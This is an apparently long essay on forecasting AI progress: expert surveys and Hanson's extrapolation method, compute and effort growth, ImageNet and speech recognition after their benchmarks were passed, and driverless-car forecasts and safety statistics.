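If a field is estimated to have come 5% of the way to human-level AI in twenty years, it would need another 380 years at the same rate, or another 180 if the estimate is 10%. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and perhaps many centuries.

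### What Hanson's experts answered

Hanson kept asking researchers this question at workshops and talks until 2017. They had to judge their field as people conceived of it twenty years earlier, because in hindsight anyone can pick out areas that happened to do well. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, collected the answers in its *Hanson AI Expert Survey*. The table gives six of them, with the year in which progress would reach human level if it continued at the same rate.

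| Researcher and year | Subfield | Covered in 20 years | Human level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boi Faltings, 2013 | Constraint satisfaction (finding solutions that meet a set of conditions) | Over 100% | Already |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Language processing | 20% | 2093 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | 2192 |
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 2392 |
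| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | After 3994 |
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations that people can understand | Under 0.5% | After 5997 |

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applies Hanson's formula to about fifteen such answers. The median result was 372 years from 2020, or the year 2392. A typical answer of 5%, given in 2012, leads to the same date, 380 years after it was given.

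The calculation assumes that each subfield will keep progressing at the average pace its expert has seen, and that human-level AI will arrive when the median subfield reaches human level. AI Impacts doubts the second assumption because people might call a system AGI when only a few subfields have reached human level, or AGI might depend on subfields that don't exist yet.

Progress in language already provides a test of the method. Cardie's answer implied another 80 years, but twelve years later GPT-5 earned full marks for reading and writing on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. The ranking of the subfields has held up better than the dates. Among the subfields then short of human level, language had progressed the most, and grasping and explanation hardly at all. Researchers have still not fully closed the gaps in robotics and transparency.

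### The same question in a larger survey

In 2016, AI Impacts and several academics included a version of Hanson's question in a much larger survey. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. To avoid attracting mainly people with strong views, they kept the survey to about 12 minutes and did not mention its content in the invitation. Respondents and non-respondents were similar in seniority, citations and country of origin. Each participant received a random selection of the questions, some about narrower milestones, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems.

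Grace and colleagues asked participants when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defining it as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some participants estimated the date directly. Others first considered particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then estimated when machines could do every occupation.

The remaining approach was Hanson's, and AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the exact questions. Participants named the research area they had worked in longest and how many years they had worked in it. They then estimated how far the area had progressed since they started, as a fraction of the distance from where it stood then to roughly human-level ability at its tasks. Hanson had asked about a fixed period of twenty years, while this survey used each participant's time in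 the area.

AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 answers and left out people who said their area had already reached human level. The table shows the median time left for different groups.

| Answers included | Years left from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's informal survey | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 36 | 2056 |
| At least 20 years in the subfield | 142 | 2162 |
| At least 10 years in the subfield | 86 | 2106 |
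| Less than 10 years in the subfield | 24 | 2044 |
| Answers about machine learning as a whole | 32 | 2052 |
| Answers about narrower subfields | 44 | 2064 |

Experience explains part of the difference between 36 and 372 years, though only eight people had worked in their subfield for twenty years or more. AI Impacts suggests that newcomers may have seen a faster average pace because most of the progress was recent, or that they may overrate the progress they have seen.

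The formula may also contribute to veterans' later dates, because for any given fraction, the time left is proportional to the length of the career. Someone who answers 20% after five years in a field gets a forecast of 20 more years, but the same answer after twenty years gives 80. If people tend to pick a modest round number however long they have worked, veterans will get later dates even when they see the field as newcomers do.

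The answers about machine learning as a whole are also hard to reconcile with the rest. They imply that the field will reach human-level performance twelve years before its subfields do, although the whole should not get there before its parts. Respondents were probably reporting a rough impression more than a measurement.

### Whether to trust the fraction or the date

Researchers who gave a date directly were far more optimistic than Hanson's experts. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson argued for trusting experienced researchers' sense of how far the field has come over these direct forecasts. He said that people who have seen many problems in AI can list the simplifications that made a famous success possible, such as AlphaGo's 2016 win against one of the world's best players of the board game Go. People without that experience are more tempted to conclude that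 a system that can do this can soon do anything. Hanson still thought human-level AI was a century or more away.

Hanson also distrusted the direct dates because they change with the wording, and the survey data support this complaint. Researchers asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence was as likely as not gave a median answer of 40 years away, while others asked for the probability that it would arrive within 40 years gave a median of 30%. Asking about occupations instead of tasks made a larger difference. Combining all the answers, Grace and colleagues found an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, but at every occupation only within 122 years. Since occupations consist of tasks, the date for occupations should not be later.

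However, the inconsistency of the dates doesn't show that the fractions are accurate. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* lists possible explanations for the disagreement, including that both questions are hopelessly difficult and the answers meaningless, and that people use different scales when they judge progress and acceleration. A researcher who says that progress is steady may mean that the fraction covered grows by a constant percentage each year, which would give a much earlier date than a straight line does.

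AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, when 738 researchers replied (17%), and again in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 round, which invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, offered a $50 reward and received 2,778 replies (15%). The median extrapolation from fractions was now 19 years, while the direct question gave 24 years and the question about occupations gave 93.

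The 19-year estimate may not be directly comparable with the earlier 36-year one. Grace and colleagues describe dividing the time worked by the fraction covered, but do not mention subtracting the years already worked. If they skipped that step, the time remaining would be less than 19 years.

The direct forecast moved only from 2061 to 2060 between 2016 and 2022, then fell to 2047 in 2023. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, another round took place in 2024, but its results had not been released as of October 2025. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

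### Counting effort instead of years

In 2016, 67% of respondents said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their career, and only 10% said it had been faster in the first. Extending a straight line leaves out this acceleration because it assumes a constant rate of progress. One plausible cause of the acceleration is that the field had more researchers, money and computing power every year. If progress depends on these inputs, a year late in a career brings more progress than a year at the beginning, and future years will bring even more.

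Suppose a field has covered 5% of the distance in twenty years, while its effort grew continuously at 10% a year. Suppose also that progress is proportional to the total effort since the start. After t years, total effort is proportional to

e^(0.1t) − 1

At twenty years this equals 6.39. Covering the full distance takes twenty times as much, or 127.8, which the field reaches after 48.6 years. It therefore has about 29 years to go instead of 380. (If effort rises in yearly steps of 10%, the answer is just under 30.)

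The next table varies what happens to effort from today.

| Assumption | Years left |
|---|---|
| Progress is the same every year, as in Hanson's method | 380 |
| Effort stops growing today | 164 |
| Effort grows for ten more years, then stays level | 64 |
| Effort keeps growing, but halving it would cost only 30% of progress | 50 |
| Effort keeps growing, and progress is proportional to it | 29 |

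Even if effort never grows again, the estimated time left falls by more than half. This is because Hanson's method extends the field's average pace over the twenty years, and by the end of that period the field is moving at about twice that pace.

Besides the growth rate, the 29-year figure assumes that the expert's 5% estimate is right and that each unit of effort produces as much progress near the end as at the beginning, although the remaining problems may be harder. It also assumes that the whole 5% came from effort during the twenty years. This last assumption holds by definition, because Hanson asked how far the field had come from where it stood twenty years earlier.

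The surveys offer some evidence on whether progress is proportional to research effort. AI Impacts asked how much less progress there would have been over the past decade with half as much researcher effort. If progress were proportional to effort, the answer would be 50%. The median answer was 30% in 2016 and, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 25% in 2022. A 30% loss implies that yearly progress grows roughly with the square root of effort, and the 50 years in the table is calculated from that relationship.

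The answers about hardware are closer to Hanson's straight line. Participants read that computing had become 20 times cheaper over ten years, and imagined that it had become only five times cheaper, which is about half as much on a logarithmic scale. The median answer in 2016 was that the field would have made 50% less progress. This is roughly what we would expect if every tenfold increase in computing power produced the same amount of progress. Exponential growth in computing would then produce steady progress, and a straight line would be correct for as long as that growth lasted.

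But the growth could not last long enough. At that pace, computing becomes 400 times cheaper in twenty years. If that covers 5% of the distance to human level, the other 95% requires nineteen more such periods, which would make computing about 10^49 times cheaper than today. No physical machine could provide this. Anyone who accepts both the 5% and the logarithmic rule should expect progress from cheaper hardware to stop far short of human level rather than reach it in 2392.

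The rule that progress is strictly proportional to computing power fails for the opposite reason. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), the forecaster Tamay Besiroglu estimated that developers used one to ten billion times as much computing power to train the biggest models of 2025 as they had used for AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. If the field had covered 5% of the distance by 2012 and progress were proportional to total training compute, a twentyfold increase would have been enough to reach human level, and the field would have got there within about two years. The true relationship, if there is a stable one, probably lies between the two rules.

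### How long the inputs can keep growing

The main objection to the 29-year forecast is that effort cannot grow exponentially for long. In the example, the field's yearly effort reaches about 17 times today's level by the final year. A small field might be able to grow that much. AI's actual inputs are already large and have been growing far faster than 10% a year, so AI is closer to the limits of such growth.

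Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, discussed these limits in 2025. The computing power behind the largest training runs had been growing about fivefold a year. Edelman expected this to slow to between 2.5 and 3 times a year, because some of the growth had come from running the same chips for longer. Training runs already took several months. Extending them much further delays the product, and a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods.

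Edelman and Sevilla still expected a run of about 10^29 operations by the end of the decade, a thousand times more than the largest runs of 2025. That requires average growth of about four times a year, which fits best with a gradual slowdown. Edelman thought companies could keep up the fivefold pace for at least another couple of years by using whole clusters of chips for a single model.

AI companies' revenue was growing more slowly than compute. Sevilla estimated it at tens of billions of dollars a year, roughly tripling annually, and thought it could double every year until 2030. Spending on chips, chip factories and data centres might then reach trillions of dollars a year.

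Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who had both worked on forecasts at Epoch AI, looked for the point where growth in training compute would become too expensive. Based on limits such as energy and chip production, Besiroglu estimated that training compute could grow by another three or four orders of magnitude. Beyond that, developers would need a sizeable share of world output to pay for data centres, power supplies and factories. Chip production still had some slack in 2025, since most of the chip maker TSMC's capacity went to products such as mobile phone chips. Training compute would reach Besiroglu's limit in about 2030 if it grew fivefold a year, or some time between 2031 and 2035 at Edelman's slower rates.

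Forecasts differ greatly depending on whether progress is measured in years or in compute. Besiroglu counted the major abilities that AI had gained since about 2015, such as playing complex games, using language and abstract reasoning. One had arrived about every three years, or every three orders of magnitude of compute. Besiroglu suggested that the missing abilities might include staying coherent over long periods, acting autonomously, and fully understanding images and sound as well as text. If three are missing, the trend in years puts them nine years away. The trend in compute implies that they need nine more orders of magnitude, but only three or four are affordable at close to the recent pace, enough for one of the three. This is a large part of why Erdil and Besiroglu did not expect AI to be able to do everything a remote worker does until the 2040s.

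So far, the slowdown has not shown up in what AI systems can do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed a March 2025 article that predicted four drivers of progress would continue until 2028: larger initial training runs, reinforcement learning (training by reward), longer thinking time, and software that lets models act as agents. All four were still working in October 2026, and progress had outpaced the article's numerical forecasts for the end of 2026. AI has also begun to supply some of the research effort, which forecasts that count only money, chips and people leave out. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI.

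### Centuries or a few years

Erdil pointed out that a forecaster can get almost any date by choosing which trend to extend. People who extend the trend in AI's performance on tests tend to get 2027 or 2030. AI had automated only a very small fraction of the economy by 2025, and extending that fraction, as Erdil said Hanson likes to do, gives a date centuries away. Erdil rejected both estimates and preferred to count the major abilities that AI still lacks.

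Benchmark scores and the extent of automation can both describe the same technology accurately. Benchmark scores rise earlier because researchers build tests from tasks that are easy to specify and score, whereas automating a job usually requires AI to do many different tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu used the example of travel agents, who spend only a small part of their working time booking flights, so a system that can book flights does not replace them. If a job consists of ten tasks and AI learns one a year, the share of such jobs that AI can do entirely stays at zero for nine years and jumps to 100% in the tenth. A forecaster who extends the trend in the ninth year will wrongly predict that the share will stay at zero.

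## Image and speech recognition after the tests were passed

Forecasters have better evidence for image recognition than experts' impressions, because researchers have measured it on the same test for more than a decade. The test is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A system has to assign each picture to one of 1,000 categories, such as "computer mouse", "barbershop" and "Saharan horned viper". It learns from about 1.28 million labelled pictures, and researchers usually score it on another 50,000.

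Researchers measure image recognition with two kinds of error. Top-1 error is the share of pictures for which the system's first guess differs from the label. Top-5 error is the share for which none of its five best guesses matches the label, so it is never higher than top-1 error. The best model of 2018 had a top-1 error of 17% and a top-5 error of 4%.

In 2012 the neural network AlexNet won the yearly ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 16.4%, ten points ahead of the runner-up, as *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) recounts. The winners' error fell to 11% in 2013 and 7% in 2014. The usual estimate of human error, about 5%, comes mainly from one researcher, Andrej Karpathy, who practised on the categories and then labelled 1,500 test pictures. Models' error fell below that estimate in early 2015.

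Extrapolation would have worked well up to that point. The winning error fell by about 35% a year between 2012 and 2014. At that pace it would have reached 5% in mid-2015, only a few months later than it actually did. But the same pace would have brought it to 1.3% in 2018, a third of the true figure.

### A forecast of 5% error by 2025

In the best-known forecast for ImageNet, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (*Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, 2021) extended the gains of recent years and found that the best systems should reach a top-1 error of 5% by 2025. Top-1 error had fallen from about 43.5% with AlexNet to 11.5% with the best systems of 2020. That is a fall of 15% a year, and five more years at this pace give 5.0%.

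Their main concern was the amount of computing needed to reduce errors. In theory, making the error k times smaller takes at least k² times as much data. The network has to grow along with the data, and the computing needed for training depends on the two multiplied together, so it rises by a factor of at least k⁴. Halving the error should therefore take at least 16 times as much computing.

The actual figure was much higher. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) plotted the error of published models against the computing each one needed, with both on logarithmic scales. The slope of the line was −0.11, which means that computing rose with roughly the ninth power of the improvement. Halving the error therefore takes about 500 (2⁹) times as much computing. The 95% confidence interval for the power ran from 7 to 13.9. Computing explained only 43% of the variation in performance,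 so models that used similar amounts of computing could perform very differently.

They then extended the relationship to lower error rates. The table shows the result for two curves, which fitted the existing data about equally well.

| Top-1 error | Operations, power law | Cost | Operations, exponential | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% (2020) | 10^23 | $1 million | 10^23 | $1 million |
| 5% | 10^28 | $100 billion | 10^36 | $10^19 |
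| 1% | 10^37 | $10^20 | 10^129 | $10^112 |

The 2021 article used the cheaper curve, on which training the 5% system would cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month. Even this curve is steeper than the ninth power. Cutting the error rate from 11.5% to 5% is a 2.3-fold improvement, and 2.3⁹ is about 1,800, but the projected increase in computing is 100,000-fold. That fits a power of about 14, which the researchers found when they estimated computing from the number of chips, their speed and the training time.

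Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to spend this much. They expected researchers either to find cheaper methods or to give up on the problem and let progress slow. Their projected date and cost were therefore not a single prediction, since they calculated the date by assuming that progress would continue, and the cost was a reason to think it would not.

### What happened by 2025

The field did not reach 5%. In May 2022, *CoCa* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported a top-1 error of 9.0% for a model trained on pictures and their captions. The trend line gives about 8.3% for that year. Nine months later, *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) lowered the record by 0.1 percentage points. In November 2023, *OmniVec* (Srivastava and Sharma, 2023) reported a larger improvement, to 7.6%, for a network that also learned from video, sound, text and 3D scans. That was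 close to the 7.0% the line gives for 2023, but most other leading models stayed near 9%.

Training costs also stayed far below the projection. CoCa's main training run took about five days on 2,048 of Google's TPUv4 chips, which could have performed at most 2.4×10^23 operations in that time. That would cost a few million dollars by Thompson and colleagues' conversion. The steeper 2020 power law implies that a 9% error would require about 3×10^24 operations, roughly ten times as many. The comparison is crude because the published projections are rounded to whole powers of ten.

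Better methods probably explain most of the saving. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu extended Thompson and colleagues' data and separated the effects of computing, data and algorithms. They estimated that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given accuracy every nine months. Over five years, this rate would reduce the $100 billion to about $1 billion. But their 95% interval for the halving time runs from 4 to 25 months, which gives a price between $3 million and $19 billion.

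The estimate also depends on the target accuracy. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an easy target by then, halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that hard targets make algorithms look far more important, because the early methods might never have reached them with any realistic amount of computing.

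Nobody tested the projection at 10^28 operations. The largest training runs of 2025 were for general-purpose models and used around 10^26. Developers of image models used much less. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) gives a lower bound of 3×10^22 operations for training SigLIP 2, a recent network that converts pictures into a form other models can use. Companies had little reason to pay a billion dollars for a few more points on ImageNet when the same computing could improve a model that also wrote text and code.

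### Errors in the answer key

Many of ImageNet's labels are wrong, which gave the 5% target a problem that more computing could not solve. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 test pictures with seven trained annotators, who could consult models' suggestions. They found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect, including those of the 3.8% of pictures that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of the pictures show things from several categories, although the original test accepts only one answer.

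Someone who named only what was really in each picture would therefore have a top-1 error of at least 12%. The best models of 2020 were already slightly below that. To reach 5%, a model would have to match the wrong label on more than half of the mislabelled pictures, even if it made no other mistakes.

Models can reproduce some of the wrong labels. EVA-02, the most accurate of the ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested, scored 91.3% against the original labels on pictures that show at least one valid category. Its scores on different groups of pictures imply that it repeated the wrong label on at least a third of the 4,150 mislabelled ones. The training labels probably contain similar mistakes, which a model can learn.

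Correcting the labels barely changed EVA-02's score but raised the score of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, from 72.5% to 77.6%. Some of the specialised models' lead on the old labels therefore came from familiarity with ImageNet's particular errors. Models can get below the error floor set by wrong labels, but below it, a lower error rate doesn't necessarily mean better recognition.

The earlier progress was real, though. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) showed people the models' supposed mistakes and asked whether they were clearly wrong. More accurate models made fewer clear mistakes. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) had experts review every remaining mistake. Nearly half were valid alternative labels, according to the summary in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), but people could readily see that about 40% were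 wrong.

Harder tests can make the labelling problem worse, because researchers who collect the pictures that models get wrong also collect mislabelled ones. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined 103 models on ImageNet-Hard, a test of 10,980 difficult pictures. The five best models made between 42% and 48% of their errors on pictures that reviewers or other models had flagged as mislabelled.

### The same test with new photographs

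The error curve also didn't show how much the scores depended on the particular pictures in the test. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took pictures from Flickr that were uploaded at about the same time as the originals. They had at least ten workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judge each picture, using instructions similar to the original ones. They then chose ten pictures per category, 10,000 in all, so that the rate at which workers agreed with the labels matched the rate for the original pictures, and removed any errors they noticed.

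Every model did worse, most by 11 to 14 points. The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress. The table gives top-1 accuracy for three of these models and for two later ones from Yu and colleagues that did not train on ImageNet's labels.

| Model | Original pictures | New pictures | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
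| ResNet-152 (2015) | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet (2018) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| CLIP (2021) | 76.2% | 70.1% | 6.1 |
| CoCa (2022) | 86.3% | 80.7% | 5.6 |

Recht and colleagues found that the models' ranking hardly changed on the new pictures, and that each point gained on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one. This is evidence against the obvious explanation, that researchers had spent years adjusting their models to the old test, because later models should then have gained little on the new pictures. It doesn't rule out every form of overfitting, because all the models might have lost the same amount to it.

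The researchers think the new pictures were slightly harder. When they chose the pictures that workers had recognised most consistently, the models scored about two points higher than on the original test. Average accuracy differed by 14 points between the two new versions, although all the pictures came from the same pool and the researchers had checked the labels. They did not measure how well people did on the new ImageNet pictures. In a similar experiment with CIFAR-10, a test with small pictures and ten categories, people did about as well on the new pictures as on the old ones. Wrong labels may also explain part of the drop, since Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 new pictures are mislabelled. But they assume that models behave the same way on both sets, which is doubtful if one set is harder.

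Recht and colleagues describe the effect of difficulty with a simple model:

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Here, s is a model's skill, μ is the average difficulty of the pictures, and σ is the spread in difficulty. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If μ rises by a fixed amount, a model near 50% accuracy loses more percentage points than one near 100%. So a better model's smaller drop doesn't prove that it copes better with change.

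CoCa still did better than this would predict. The increase in difficulty that lowered PNASNet's score from 82.9% to 72.2% would lower a model's score from 86.3% to about 77%, but CoCa scored 80.7%. It had learned from billions of pictures with labels or captions, which covered far more situations than ImageNet's training set. It also scored 82.7% on ObjectNet, which shows household objects from odd angles and in unusual places. Only a year earlier, Thompson and colleagues had cited work in which changes of pose nearly halved the accuracy of image recognition systems.

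Newer comparisons are more mixed. Volkov and colleagues tested models on pictures of toys, drawings and other imitations of real objects. EfficientNetV2, a specialised network, lost 9.8 points on these pictures, while GPT-5.4 lost only 2.3, though EfficientNetV2 still scored higher. When they removed the background around individual objects, EVA-02 lost more than 33 points and fell below Gemma 4, a general-purpose model that lost about 16. Broader training has reduced models' sensitivity to such changes but not eliminated it, and models in 2026 still make simple visual mistakes that photo-naming tests would not reveal.

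AlexNet already had the weakness that Recht and colleagues found, but it was easy to overlook at the time because AlexNet got 43.5% of the ordinary test pictures wrong. Switching to the new pictures increased its errors by only 29%, compared with 63% for PNASNet. As the known errors disappeared, distribution shift accounted for a larger share of those that remained, and researchers had more reason to study it. They could not have learned this from even an accurate extension of the ImageNet curve, because every point on the curve came from the same pictures.

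### Speech beyond the telephone

The standard test for speech recognition was Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations, scored by the share of words a system got wrong. By April 2018, systems made about as many errors on it as human listeners did. Language Log's *All problems are not solved* quotes the speech researcher Michael Picheny, who was about to give a talk on the remaining problems. He listed accents, noise and echoes, different speaking styles, quick adaptation to new subjects, and the use of several languages.

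Recordings of several people raised another problem, working out who is speaking when. In a 2018 contest on this task, the winning system was wrong about half the time on some kinds of recording, even though the organisers had marked where the speech was. Switchboard could not have revealed this problem because each of its conversations has two speakers on separate telephone lines.

Matching people on Switchboard would remove one item from a list of open problems, and Picheny's talk alone would add five. But one project could address several of the new items. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on 680,000 hours of varied audio from the web, and it made progress on accents, noise and unfamiliar subjects at the same time. It was about as accurate on clear audiobook readings as an older system trained on that kind of recording, but made less than half as many errors on average across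 other kinds. It did not identify the speakers, so developers who needed that had to combine it with a separate system.

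## Driverless cars

A driverless car that fails on an unfamiliar road can kill someone, while a speech recogniser that fails on an unfamiliar accent just produces a bad transcript. Developers of driverless cars therefore had to deal with rare situations before they could sell any rides. Most expected this to take only a few years.

People who predicted that driverless cars would arrive soon had some reason for optimism. In 2004 the American defence research agency DARPA offered a prize for a vehicle that could drive itself about 140 miles across the Mojave Desert, and the best entrant got just over seven miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year, and in 2007 six finished a course with traffic in a mock town. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected driverless cars in real towns soon afterwards.

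### The forecasts and their dates

| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people can ride in driverless cars | 2017 | Began in suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Nissan, 2013 | Several affordable self-driving models | 2020 | Nissan sold only driver assistance |
| Chris Urmson, Google, 2015 | Urmson's 11-year-old son will not need a driving licence | 2019 | No such car or service |
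| Ford, 2016 | Robotaxis without steering wheel or pedals, in large numbers | 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides are in self-driving cars | 2021 | Human drivers still gave nearly all rides |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 | Tesla missed the date |
| General Motors, 2017 | A large robotaxi service in dense cities | 2019 | GM postponed it, then stopped funding it in 2024 |
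| Waymo, 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day | 2022 | Roughly a tenth of those trips by September 2026 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 | None |

All nine forecasts failed. Brin's came closest, because Google's project, which became Waymo in 2016, opened a service with nobody at the wheel about three years after the date he gave. Several of the others were targets that a company set for its engineers or announced to investors. An early date was useful for both purposes, so these forecasts are weaker evidence of what engineers privately expected.

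### Miles per takeover

The most quoted trend line came from California, where companies that test self-driving cars with a safety driver must report each year how far the cars drove and how often the driver took over or the software handed back control. Google's first report, which ran to November 2015, works out to one takeover every 1,244 miles. Waymo's figure for 2020 was one every 29,945 miles, a 24-fold improvement, or a doubling about every 13 months.

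According to *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), human drivers in the United States have about 190 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 526,000 miles. A forecaster who treated each takeover as a crash that the safety driver prevented, and extended the trend from 2020, would have predicted that Waymo would match human drivers in about the middle of 2025. A year later the forecast looked much worse, because Waymo's figure for 2021 fell to 7,965 miles per takeover. Waymo had expanded its testing in San Francisco, where driving is harder than in the suburbs, which probably explains much of the fall.

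Yet the cars were already crashing less often than human drivers by then. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes serious enough for a police report per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is one such crash every 780,000 miles, about a hundred times the distance between takeovers in 2021.

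Most takeovers would not have ended in a crash. Google replayed the 341 takeovers from its first report in simulation and found 13 in which the car would have hit something. A cautious safety driver takes over early, which makes the software look worse, and testing on quiet roads makes it look better. Companies also had some discretion over which takeovers to report. Once a car drives with nobody at the wheel, there are no takeovers to count, although that is when the measure would matter most.

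### Why a good demonstration is weak evidence

The "long tail" usually means situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter. These situations make progress hard for a passenger to notice. Suppose a car fails once every 1,000 miles, and engineers halve the failure rate every year. Reaching one failure per million miles requires a thousandfold improvement, which takes ten years because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

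| Year | Miles per failure | Chance that a ten-mile demonstration goes perfectly | Failures a year in a fleet that drives 200 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 99.0% | 200,000 |
| 5 | 32,000 | 99.97% | 6,250 |
| 10 | 1,024,000 | 99.999% | 195 |

A journalist who took a ten-mile ride every year from year 0 to year 10 would almost certainly have eleven perfect rides and see no improvement. The journalist could not tell from the first ride that the product was ten years away.

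The failure rate also doesn't show how many different problems there are. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of difficult situation, and a car meets each kind once per million miles. It would then meet a difficult situation every 1,000 miles on average, the same rate as if there were 10,000 kinds and it met each once per ten million miles. By 2015 Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles, which would have been enough to meet about 73% of the 1,000 kinds but only 12% of the 10,000.

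The difference affects the forecast date. If engineers fixed every situation the first time a car encountered it, halving the failure rate would take about 700,000 miles with the shorter list and 7 million with the longer. Some situations are rarer than others, so engineers would fix the common ones first, and each halving would take more driving than the last. With a fleet of constant size, progress would slow. Halving the failure rate every year requires a growing fleet or a simulator that can produce situations no car has encountered.

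### Where 275 million miles comes from

Deaths are the rarest failure and the hardest to measure. Kalra and Paddock, who worked at RAND, asked how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it kills no more often than human drivers do. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a fleet has the same rate, its chance of getting through any one mile without a death is

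R = 1 − 0.0000000109

and its chance of getting through n miles is Rⁿ. The fleet passes the test once this chance has fallen to 5%, because a record that clean would then be very unlikely for a fleet no better than people:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) ≈ 275 million miles

Driverless Future, a blog on the industry, argued in 2016 that the calculation should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. That change raises the answer only to 291 million miles.

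A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over 275 million miles, so it would fail the test 95% of the time. Even a fleet with 80% fewer deaths would pass only 55% of the time. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 8.8 billion miles of driving to measure a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%, and 5 billion to show that a fleet with a 20% lower rate is safer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection has limited force here, because both distances would involve dozens of deaths, and the figure of 275 million miles doesn't use the normal distribution.

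A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock correctly concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo began carrying passengers based on other evidence, such as simulations and reconstructions of fatal crashes, and collected the miles afterwards. Waymo (2023) reported its first million miles with nobody at the wheel in February 2023. By the end of June 2026 the total on Waymo's safety page was 271.3 million, and at about 50 million miles a quarter the fleet must have passed 275 million in July.

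Waymo has not passed the test, though. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo did nothing wrong, but the death still counts because the human death rate also includes crashes in which one of the drivers was blameless. Waymo's own comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. Crashes that cause either are about twenty times as common as deaths, so a difference can be detected after far fewer miles.

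### What became visible once the cars could drive

Engineers knew from the start that a car would have to cope with snow, roadworks and fire engines. According to *The AI Progress Paradox*, nobody could grasp how many such cases there were until cars operated on real streets. The essay points out that a car must be able to stay in its lane before it can get far enough to meet windblown rubbish, and must handle rubbish before it can cover enough miles to meet many emergency crews.

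Some of the cases were hard to foresee. People in San Francisco found they could disable a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. Other cars entered fire scenes, and one from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, drove into a construction area and stopped in wet concrete.

Cruise's worst failure came in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. The car then tried to pull over, as a car normally should after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company never recovered.

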